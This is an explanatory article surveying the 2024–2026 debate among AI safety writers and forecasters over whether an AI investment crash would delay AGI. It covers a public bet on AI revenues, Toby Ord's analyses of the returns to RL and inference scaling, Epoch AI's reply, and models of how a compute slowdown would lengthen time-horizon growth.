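# What an AI market crash would mean for AGI timelines: the debate among AI safety researchers and forecasters

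## The forum debate over a crash, May 2024 to late 2025

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do about all the cognitive work people can do. A timeline is usually a probability distribution over years. Much of the argument about timelines happens on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement. The movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds a good deal of AI safety work. From May 2024, writers on both sites argued about how a financial crash would affect those estimates.

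Improving language models takes money because companies must pay for compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Researchers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training uses compute in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to how its attempts score. Models improve fairly predictably with more compute, but each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the previous amount, commonly put at ten times. A company can also let a finished model use more compute each time it answers, which is called inference scaling.

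Investors' money buys chips, data centres and electricity. Some of the resulting compute serves customers, and the rest, called R&D compute, goes to experiments, training and AI systems that do research themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Investors' money also pays the researchers who run those experiments and find methods that give the same capability for less compute, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. A common measure of the resulting capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anyone who extends the trend in time horizons into the future also assumes that this funding will continue.

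The words "crash" and "bubble" cover three different events in this debate: a fall in AI share prices, a fall in AI investment, and a fall in the compute that researchers can use. A large, lasting fall in investment is an AI bust. Any of these events can happen without the others. Share prices may halve while Google keeps building data centres with its advertising profits, and investment may stop while existing data centres keep running. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, an EA Forum post of November 2025, defines a bubble as a period when asset prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. This definition covers only prices, so drawing conclusions about AGI from it takes further argument.

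### Todd's estimate

The writer Benjamin Todd made an early attempt at that argument in May 2024, starting from Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. By Todd's count, its shares had fallen 60% in 2022 and more than 50% in 2018. Option prices at the time implied annual volatility of about 60%, which Todd took to mean roughly a 15% chance that the shares would lose more than half their value within a year.

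Todd's figure lies between the results of two simple calculations. Volatility here is the standard deviation of the yearly logarithmic return. A halving is a logarithmic return of −0.69, which is 1.16 standard deviations below zero when volatility is 0.60. If returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a fall at least that large is about 12%. The standard option-pricing model, ignoring interest, centres the curve at −0.18 and gives about 20%.

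A commenter estimated only 5%, using the delta of a put option, a contract that pays out if the shares fall below a set price. Delta is the change in the option's price when the shares move by a dollar. Traders often use it as a rough probability, but it is a poor one for a very volatile stock. At 60% volatility, the same standard model gives this option a delta of about 7% but about a 20% chance of paying out, so the commenter's figure is little reason to doubt Todd's.

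This could happen without any serious failure of the technology. Spending on chips in 2024 was already based on an expectation that AI software revenues would reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. Todd thought that a single year without revenue doubling, or a rise in interest rates, might set off a sell-off. Todd was not pessimistic about AI, and held about half of a personal share portfolio in AI companies.

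Todd wrote that a 50% fall in AI stocks could maybe lengthen the wait for transformative AI by "a couple of years". (Writers usually define transformative AI by the size of its effect on the world and AGI by what it can do, so the two can arrive at different times.) Young companies without revenue would struggle to raise capital, and the crash might also be a sign that investors had come to expect slower adoption. Todd gave no calculation for this estimate, and later added that past spending had already paid for some of the coming growth in compute.

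The post focused more on the people who work on AI safety. Many of their donors hold wealth that rises and falls with AI stocks. Todd warned that after a crash, the public might also dismiss those who had raised concerns about AI as people who fell for another bubble, even if timelines had hardly changed.

### Finance as input and as indicator

Todd had mentioned lost capital and lost confidence together, but a commenter in an October 2025 EA Forum thread distinguished between them. The thread opened with the question of whether a burst bubble would change people's minds about near-term AGI, and the commenter replied that the answer depends on whether finance is treated as an input to AGI or an indicator of it. Finance is an input because it pays for training runs, so even someone convinced that language models lead to AGI could expect a crash to slow things down. It is also an indicator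 because the level of investment reflects what people with money at stake expect. The commenter added that anyone who would lengthen their timelines after a market collapse for this second reason must also shorten them after "insane market growth".

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date. They think an AI bust before then is 30% likely if AGI will arrive by that date, and 50% likely if it won't. The overall chance of a bust is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 40%, of which 15 percentage points come from cases where AGI arrives by the date. After a bust, their probability of AGI by that date should be 15/40, or 37.5%. If no bust comes, it should be 35/60, or about 58%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to the original 50%, so someone who would drop to 37.5% after a bust but stay at 50% without one is making a mistake.

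The size of the update depends on what causes the bust. The commenter listed several possible triggers that have little to do with how good the models are, including export controls on rare earths and trouble in Taiwan involving TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips. If such a bust is equally likely whether AGI is near or far, say 40% either way, it is not evidence for either and the 50% estimate stays the same. The bust can still greatly affect when AGI arrives, since a blockade of Taiwan, for example, would cut off the supply of chips despite being no evidence about language models.

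### Whether less money would mean slower progress

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the input effect would be small. Talk of a bubble had suddenly become common in October 2025, which Mowshowitz attributed largely to a run of circular deals in which AI companies and their suppliers invested in and bought from one another. Mowshowitz found the arguments for a bubble weak and gave about a 25% chance that the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy American share index, would fall 20% and stay down for six months at some point in the next few years. Mowshowitz counted about five such falls in the wider market in fifty years. That rate implies a chance of about 27% over three years, so the 25% estimate includes almost no extra risk specific to AI.

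Mowshowitz also argued against reading much into any fall in share prices. If a price includes a small chance of an enormous payoff, it has to fall when the payoff does not arrive on schedule. People would then say the bubble had burst, even though AI might still transform the economy a few years later. Mowshowitz expected that in most such cases the fall would slow progress only slightly.

One reader questioned this, because timelines seemed to depend on the labs' ability to raise huge sums for data centres and to pay skilled people to produce training data, and frightened investors might hold back even from projects that made economic sense. Another reader answered that the US or Chinese government could pay instead. A reply in the discussion *Finance and AI Timelines* also guesses that if private money ran out, the fear of losing the race would bring in state funds. It was responding to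 the worry that when money gets tight, investors want profits, and labs then move people from scaling and basic research to products. In that case, a lab could keep most of its revenue through a bust and still make slower progress towards AGI.

The most detailed exchange about what a crash would do to compute took place in April 2025. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt (2025), who wants to restrict AI companies, urged people worried about AI to prepare to campaign against the labs while a crash had weakened them. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, replied that a slump would hurt the owners of data centres more than the labs. Labs can quickly cut spending on training and research, but the data centres that serve customers cost far more and take years to pay for themselves. In a slump, their owners would have too much capacity and rents would fall, which might roughly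 offset the labs' loss of funding. Nesov thought the bigger danger was that the technology giants would lose interest in the AI companies they support, leaving the labs unable to afford research on the same scale.

Remmelt conceded that this was a solid point and that it made the outlook more worrying. Chips last at least three years. Researchers with cheap compute and no manager pressing for the next product would be free to try new designs, and might find one that needs much less compute and data. A bust could therefore speed up algorithmic progress while slowing everything else. Another commenter described the opposite effect, a loop in which models improve less, investors hold back, labs cut costs, and models improve even less.

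The writers' evidence makes it hard to choose between these accounts. Nesov's depends on a surplus of compute, but in October 2025 Mowshowitz saw a shortage, with rental prices rising even for older chips. The loop depends on labs cutting research first, which is quite likely given Nesov's own point about short notice. In these exchanges, only Todd estimated how long the delay would last, at a couple of years.

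### Whether a crash would show that AGI was far off

The sceptics treated a crash mainly as an indicator of whether AGI was near. Yarrow Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) asked readers to rethink near-term AGI from the beginning after a crash. Bouchard argued that the same optimism about AI capabilities drove both effective altruists' views and the investment, so the bubble popping would be "a strong signal" that this optimism had been misplaced. Bouchard cited Toby Ord's findings on the poor returns to scaling, the lack of profits from generative AI, and a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Another sceptic on the EA Forum was 85% to 95% sure that AI was in a bubble and expected the bubble to burst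 by about the end of 2028.

The simplest version of the argument came from a LessWrong writer, who reasoned that if language models were a quick route to AGI, the companies building them would be worth their price and there would be no bubble, so a bubble would mean they are not a quick route. The first step fails, as the same writer partly admitted by allowing that generative AI might be "completely transformational" while the companies failed to make money from it. Competitors running free models a few months behind the best could hold prices down to the cost of electricity and chips. Investors would then lose their money, but the models would be as capable as before. A crash that followed a visible stall in capability would therefore be much better evidence for Bouchard's conclusion than one that followed a price war.

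Replying to Bouchard, the commenter David Mathers observed that high share prices do not require much chance of AGI, since tools that make office workers far more productive would be worth a great deal. Bouchard agreed that the market was not pricing in AGI, and had found no serious mention of it in analysts' reports. But Bouchard used an analogy with chess to explain why a fall in prices could still be evidence about AGI. A computer that cannot play chess competently is strong evidence that AGI is not imminent, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM machine that could, turned out to be weak evidence that it was. Similarly, AI's failure to cover its costs in ordinary office work would be evidence against imminent AGI, while success there would be only weak evidence for it.

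The analogy correctly shows that updates need not be the same size in both directions. But their sizes depend on what a person expected. This works against a sceptic who is nearly certain of a bust, because a crash should change their view only a little, while the absence of one should change it a lot. For example, a hypothetical sceptic might give near-term AGI a 10% chance, and think a bust is 60% likely if AGI is near and about 93% likely if it is not. That implies a 90% chance of a bust overall. A bust would lower this sceptic's probability of near-term AGI from 10% to about 7%, while no bust would raise it to 40%.

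According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 post, OpenAI's revenue grew by around 200% to 300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%, and Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter. Companies already taking in several billion dollars a year very rarely more than double their revenue the next year. These figures undercut the sceptics' claim that businesses get little value from generative AI, but they do not settle the other half of the sceptics' case, which was about whether the companies will make a profit.

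### The bet between Remmelt and Abramovitch

One sceptic bet money on a crash. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt (2024) had forecast a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI stocks, both lasting at least three months, before August 2029. Remmelt initially put the probability at 80%, raised it to 90% in October 2024, returned it to 80% in November, and cut it to 40% in February 2025 after seeing how quickly technology leaders had gained influence over the new US government. By mid-March Remmelt had raised it to 70%, after a disappointing model from OpenAI and reports that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre deals.

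In the February revision, Remmelt noted that the fall might start from a much higher level of investment, which matters more for timelines than the number does. If investment triples and then halves, the industry will still be spending 50% more after the crash than it did before the boom.

In April 2025 Remmelt (2025), in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, looked for someone to bet against a crash within a year. Commenters remarked that the odds were, if anything, those of an optimist, since a general market crash was at least that likely. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, offered to work out terms. In the version that Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, published on 8 May, Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least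 two of three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 came in below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter came in below $8.5 billion.

At these stakes the bet breaks even if the probability of a crash is one in six. Remmelt put the chance of a crash, as the bet defined it, at about 25% and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so each expected to gain. Remmelt's expected profit was 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500, and Abramovitch's was 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800. Eleven days later Remmelt lowered the 25% estimate to one in eight, finding it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. That gave Remmelt an expected loss of $1,250, but Remmelt kept to the agreement.

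Early in 2026 Lee Bousfield, a LessWrong commenter, worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and, on a cautious estimate, $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had taken in at least $1 billion and then $1.5 billion over the same periods. Both companies had passed their thresholds for both years, and meeting the Nvidia criterion alone would not win Remmelt the bet. Abramovitch agreed, asked Remmelt for payment, and offered to make a similar bet again.

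Later figures were even further above the bet's thresholds. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at more than six times the bet's threshold for a full year. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) reported that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion. About 93% of that came from data centres, more than twelve times the bet's $8.5 billion threshold.

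Abramovitch was right about revenue, but the two had disagreed more about investment. A commenter, Emre Kaplan, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the criteria required AI companies to lose at least half their revenue, while Remmelt's stated view was that investors would pull out and most subscribers would stay. Remmelt and Abramovitch had discussed using measures of investment, such as the volume of venture-capital deals and Anthropic's valuation, but Abramovitch wanted to exclude anything that interest rates or tariffs could move, so they compromised on revenue thresholds. Remmelt's forecast of a fall in investment remains open until August 2029. The reason behind it, that the labs lose money on what they sell, still holds. The Next Web put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion in the quarter when the company took in $10 billion.

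## Toby Ord's 2025 essays on the returns to scaling

Investors tolerate losses like OpenAI's more easily when each round of spending produces a much better model. In his 2025 essays, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used published data to estimate how much improvement AI companies were getting for their compute. He concluded that the returns were poor and that the cheapest gains would soon run out. Sceptics such as Bouchard used this in their case against near-term AGI.

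*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) gathered the essays on the EA Forum for debate. Ord wrote there that halving a model's prediction error through pretraining takes about 20 doublings of compute, or a million times as much. Returns were already this poor when companies used roughly 100 times more compute at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but they paid for it because each step produced a far more useful model. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and OpenAI quietly retired it. Ord took this as a sign that pretraining had stalled. It is weak evidence, since a tenfold step should bring a smaller improvement than a hundredfold one even if the old trend still holds.

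By then the labs had turned to RL, which they used to train reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

### How much a model learns from each token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates how much information a model can learn from each token in pretraining, where it predicts one token and immediately learns the correct one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most the model can learn from it. A model that already knows which tokens are common can learn about 11 bits, and one that can mostly guess the next word from the context can learn about 3. As a check, Ord divided the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters (about 3 × 10¹³ bits) by the number of tokens it trained on (about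 10¹³), which also gives about 3 bits per token.

In RL, the model makes a whole attempt at a task and then learns only whether it succeeded. That result gives at most one bit of information, which requires a 50% success rate. At a 90% success rate it gives an average of 0.47 bits, because success is already likely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics contest. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, one bit per attempt is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in late pretraining.

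The gap grows with the length of the attempt. R1's answers were about 500 tokens long when its RL began, which makes the gap about 1,500-fold. Ord guessed that tasks taking a skilled person an hour or two need about a million tokens, which would make the gap about three-million-fold. He summarizes the gap as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warned against reading them as measurements of what it does learn. A lab can give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit. Some bits may also be worth more than others. Whether a program works always matters to the person who wanted it, while much of the information in pretraining is about details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. One LessWrong commenter noted that RL supplied perhaps a millionth of the information in OpenAI's o3 model, yet plainly accounted for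 far more than a millionth of its ability.

Ord argued that RL succeeded because it teaches narrow skills very well. It made DeepMind's systems superhuman at Go, but one that could beat any human at Go could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a little about everything people write about. Ord therefore expected reasoning models to improve quickly at the mathematics and programming their makers trained them on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. If he is right, a rising benchmark score is weaker evidence of progress towards AGI than it was in the GPT-4 era.

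### RL compared with inference and pretraining

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, examines two graphs that OpenAI released at o1's launch. One shows o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same amount. Ord had already warned, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, that a straight line on such a chart is hard to distinguish from the result of brute force.

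With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL. That figure depends on rounding the slope to half. At 33 points per 100-fold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, and at that slope the same gain would take about 7,400 times more RL.

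Ord also found that o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores using a third of the tokens, which fits the same rule. GPT-5 needed a third of o3's tokens, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much RL it used to train GPT-5, so that comparison cannot test the rule.

To include pretraining in the comparison, Ord relied on two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference improves performance about as much as 100 times more training. One of them came from a study of board games, so this is the weakest step in the argument. Matching the 1,000-fold increase in inference with RL again takes twice as many tenfold steps, which means a million times more RL compute. The table shows increases that would give about the same improvement, based on Ord's figures. The first two pretraining values follow from assuming that the same ratio holds for smaller increases.

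| Inference | RL | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10× | about 2× |
| 100× | 10,000× | about 20× |
| 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× |

Scaling up RL was still good value at first, because the labs had started from almost nothing. Getting the improvement that 100 times more inference would bring takes 10,000 times more RL. If a lab's first RL run cost $10,000, that means spending $100 million, which a large lab can afford. The same improvement costs $100 billion if the first run cost $10 million.

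By October 2025, Ord thought the labs had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Another million-fold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each. Ord expected one more tenfold increase and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase. On the figures in the table, a 100-fold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

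A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) pointed out that the information argument does not explain these slopes. If RL conveyed 10,000 times less information at every scale, its line on the chart would move sideways but stay just as steep. Ord agreed, and suggested that answers getting longer during training might explain part of the difference. R1's answers lengthened steadily, so 100 times more compute allowed only about ten times more training steps. This alone would mean that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The commenter guessed a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, well below Ord's million, and labs could reduce it by controlling the length of answers.

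### Costs that recur with every use

RL also makes a model more expensive to run. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably built on. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score at the older model's answer length. He counted any gain at equal length as a direct benefit of RL and attributed the rest to longer answers.

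On a set of hard mathematics problems, RL added 6 percentage points when reasoning length was held equal, and longer reasoning added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on a test of graduate-level science and 92% on a mock version of AIME. The longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. These shares show how much of the gain depends on longer, more expensive answers. They do not mean that a lab could skip the RL, since the older model could not have made good use of so much extra thinking. They also come from only one pair of models, which Anthropic has long since replaced.

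A company pays for training once, so the training cost per answer falls as it sells more answers. A $100 million training run costs ten cents per answer if the model gives a billion answers, and one cent if it gives ten billion. But if longer reasoning adds 30 cents to each answer, that extra cost stays the same however many answers the company sells. Ord (2025) had raised one way around this in February, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A lab can use expensive inference during training, for instance to produce good answers from which the next model learns. That could revive the scaling of pretraining or even lead to a form of self-improvement.

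In December, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applied the same concern to time horizons. Ord used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the horizon's length. o3 cost $40 per hour of human work at its most economical point, compared with $120 for a software engineer, and $350 per hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that AI could do long tasks some time before it was worth paying for. Ord noted that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

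This is the least convincing of the essays. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks take more work for people as well as machines. Rising costs are a problem only if they rise relative to what a human would charge. A later LessWrong analysis used METR's data to compare AI and human costs and found no upward trend in the ratio. Recent models completed tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons.

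The same analysis also found a flaw in Ord's method. The budget in METR's chart has to be large enough for the longest tasks the model solves, so dividing it by the much shorter horizon overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implied more than $10. Counting only successes biases the estimate towards cheap tasks, but including the failures left most models' costs about the same.

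### Epoch AI's reply

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's case. It agrees that extra inference often seems a better use of compute than extra RL for tasks that a model can already solve with more thinking. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models work at greater length, and that someone has to pay for that length.

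Its main objection was that the price of a given capability falls quickly. Smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, newer models reason more concisely, and better chips and software make each token cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI added that the decline might slow, because capable models may have a minimum size and small models that imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than in practice.

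Ord had already allowed for falling costs, though at a slower rate. In the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reasoned that consumers who pay about $1 a day might eventually pay $10, but never $1,000. Higher prices could therefore fund a tenfold rise in inference per question, but further growth would depend on efficiency, which Ord estimated was improving about threefold a year. On these assumptions, a 1,000-fold rise, equivalent to one GPT generation, would take about four years. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, so progress would slow but not stop. Another commenter replied that people will pay much more for a model that can finish much longer tasks. Ord thought this more likely for industrial uses such as programming than for consumers, but was somewhat sceptical even about industrial uses.

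Epoch AI's other objection was that Ord had read the RL slopes from a handful of points on a chart whose axis had no numbers. The November version of Ord's essay had partly dealt with this by reproducing a labelled copy of the chart, which confirmed the 100-fold ranges. The small number of points and the age of the models remain problems.

RL methods have probably also improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of training costs, and labs have since built better and more varied training tasks. Epoch AI pointed to research in which a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI's slope doubled, scaling up RL compute would improve performance as much as scaling up inference compute by the same factor, and Ord's 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would shrink to 100-fold.

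That research was on a far smaller scale. The experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) ran for up to 100,000 GPU-hours, which the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 would use up in half an hour. They do show that the training recipe matters. For example, letting the model generate attempts while training continues made much better use of compute, although the score the model was approaching stayed about the same. Ord's slope is best read as a record of how OpenAI trained two early reasoning models, not as a forecast of how RL will scale in general.

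### Whether poor returns lead to a bust

On the EA Forum in February 2026, Ord wrote that he expected growing compute to drive AI progress about half as strongly as before, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027. He allowed that some new way of using compute might take over, as RL had done after pretraining. In a later comment, he guessed that gains from longer reasoning would also flatten slightly once a chain of thought exceeded the roughly one million tokens that a model can hold at once.

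*Agent Economics*, an EA Forum post, uses another of Ord's 2025 essays to question the case for more than $2 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure. That essay modelled an AI agent as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at only about 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord has since accepted evidence that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, so agents are more likely to succeed at long tasks than the model implied.

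Ord did not predict a bust. In the LessWrong discussion, he left readers to judge for themselves "whether funding will collapse in a market correction", and treated such a collapse as a separate factor that could slow AI. He did describe how investment could stop growing. Earlier rounds of scaling paid for themselves because a better model could be sold to more people at little extra cost. If improvement instead raises the cost of every answer, scaling is no longer "self-propelling". Compute would then stop growing, which is much milder than a fall.

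A bust would also require revenue to fall short of what investors expect, and poor returns to compute do not show that it will. Halving a model's error through pretraining took a million times more compute, yet investors made money throughout those years because customers valued the improvement. The falling prices Epoch AI reports do not settle whether revenue will fall short either. They make capable AI affordable for more customers, but if the price of a task falls fivefold in a year, sellers need five times as many sales to keep their revenue level.

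Ord's figures also support a conclusion that the sceptics did not draw. The lower the returns to compute, the less a bust would delay AGI by reducing the compute available to labs. By his figures, a lab that had to cut its RL training by 90% could regain the lost performance by letting the model think three times as long.

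## Estimates of the delay from a cut in compute, November 2025 to 2026

Ord's figures describe what a lab gets from compute with the methods it already has. A bust would also slow the search for better methods. The later estimates of the delay therefore depend mostly on whether algorithmic progress would continue without new money.

### How long a bust would take to reach the labs

A reader of Todd's 2024 post argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress relies on exponential growth in investment and staff. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but replied that past spending had already paid for much of the growth to come. If companies cut back, the effects might not show for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. The reader accepted this and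 now thought it less likely that falling investment and weaker models would reinforce each other. Todd added that companies seemed to be borrowing much more of the money for data centres than in 2024, so a fall in share prices could more easily reduce investment.

The lag exists because compute takes time to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and building a data centre one to two years. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds roughly a year to the wait. Data centres ordered in the last months of a boom would therefore still be opening well into a bust, provided their owners finish them. Orders placed during a recovery would also take time to fill, so a short bust could cause a shortfall in compute that begins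 after share prices have recovered.

Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow compute growth even without a bust, since investors like to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next. If OpenAI's compute kept growing on its 2025 trend, the company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035, so some of the delay blamed on a bust would have happened anyway.

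### Horizon growth in proportion to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown in compute should slow the growth of time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute, so doubling A has the same effect on the horizon as doubling C. In the second equation, E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures the benefit of extra experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

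Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times that rate, which keeps the ratio constant. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, then effective compute, AC, grows at (1 + λ/β)g. If 1% more effective compute also always lengthens the horizon by γ%, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, which means the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. That fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

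They checked whether γ is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute, so if γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained most of the variation (R² = 0.906) over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Adjusting for Meta's use of the same text to train every size of Llama raised the R² to 0.949. However, the horizons leveled off a little at the highest levels of compute, and most were estimated from benchmark scores.

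This is decent evidence for the first equation, but it does not test the second, which assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. A bust matters mainly through the second equation. An appendix adds human researchers as another input. In that version, if a lab keeps hiring at the usual pace, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring would probably slow in a bust too, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

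Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing but more slowly from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach an 80% success rate on them seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them would happen in the years of slower growth. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

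The forecast assumed that horizons double every seven months, as they had since 2019. In METR's figures for November 2026, the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, would take another 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months at that pace and 19 months if compute growth halved. At the old pace it would take 18 months, or 37 with half the compute growth. The same proportional slowdown therefore causes a shorter delay when AI is advancing quickly. The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which horizon growth can double only if compute growth doubles too. AI may have begun to speed up AI research, which would explain the acceleration but which the model rules out by assumption.

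If compute stops growing altogether, the second equation, with E fixed, implies that algorithmic progress slows gradually. The proportional rule implies that progress stops, but that rule describes only the pace at which progress eventually settles. If β is 1, improvement becomes linear instead of exponential. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would make them 150 times more efficient, compared with about six times if compute were frozen.

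### Freezing compute in 2027 or in 2029

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, guessed that about half of algorithmic progress, "maybe a bit more", depends on growing hardware. Habryka concluded that AI would advance at around a quarter of its current speed if compute stopped growing. That figure follows if half of all progress comes directly from more compute and the rest from better algorithms, because a freeze would remove the first half and about half of the second.

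The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replied by checking this guess against its own model. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For this check, the group used one team member's settings and held both experimental and training compute constant.

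| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

The 2027 freeze makes the wait for an Automated Coder about four times as long, as Habryka guessed. The group's surveys and interviews suggest that ten times more compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times more coding labour raises it only two- or threefold. On those figures, compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Losing compute's contribution has no immediate effect, because the existing chips still run experiments, but over a dozen years it cuts software progress roughly in half. The match with Habryka's guess only modestly supports either estimate, because the model's most important number also comes from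 researchers' opinions.

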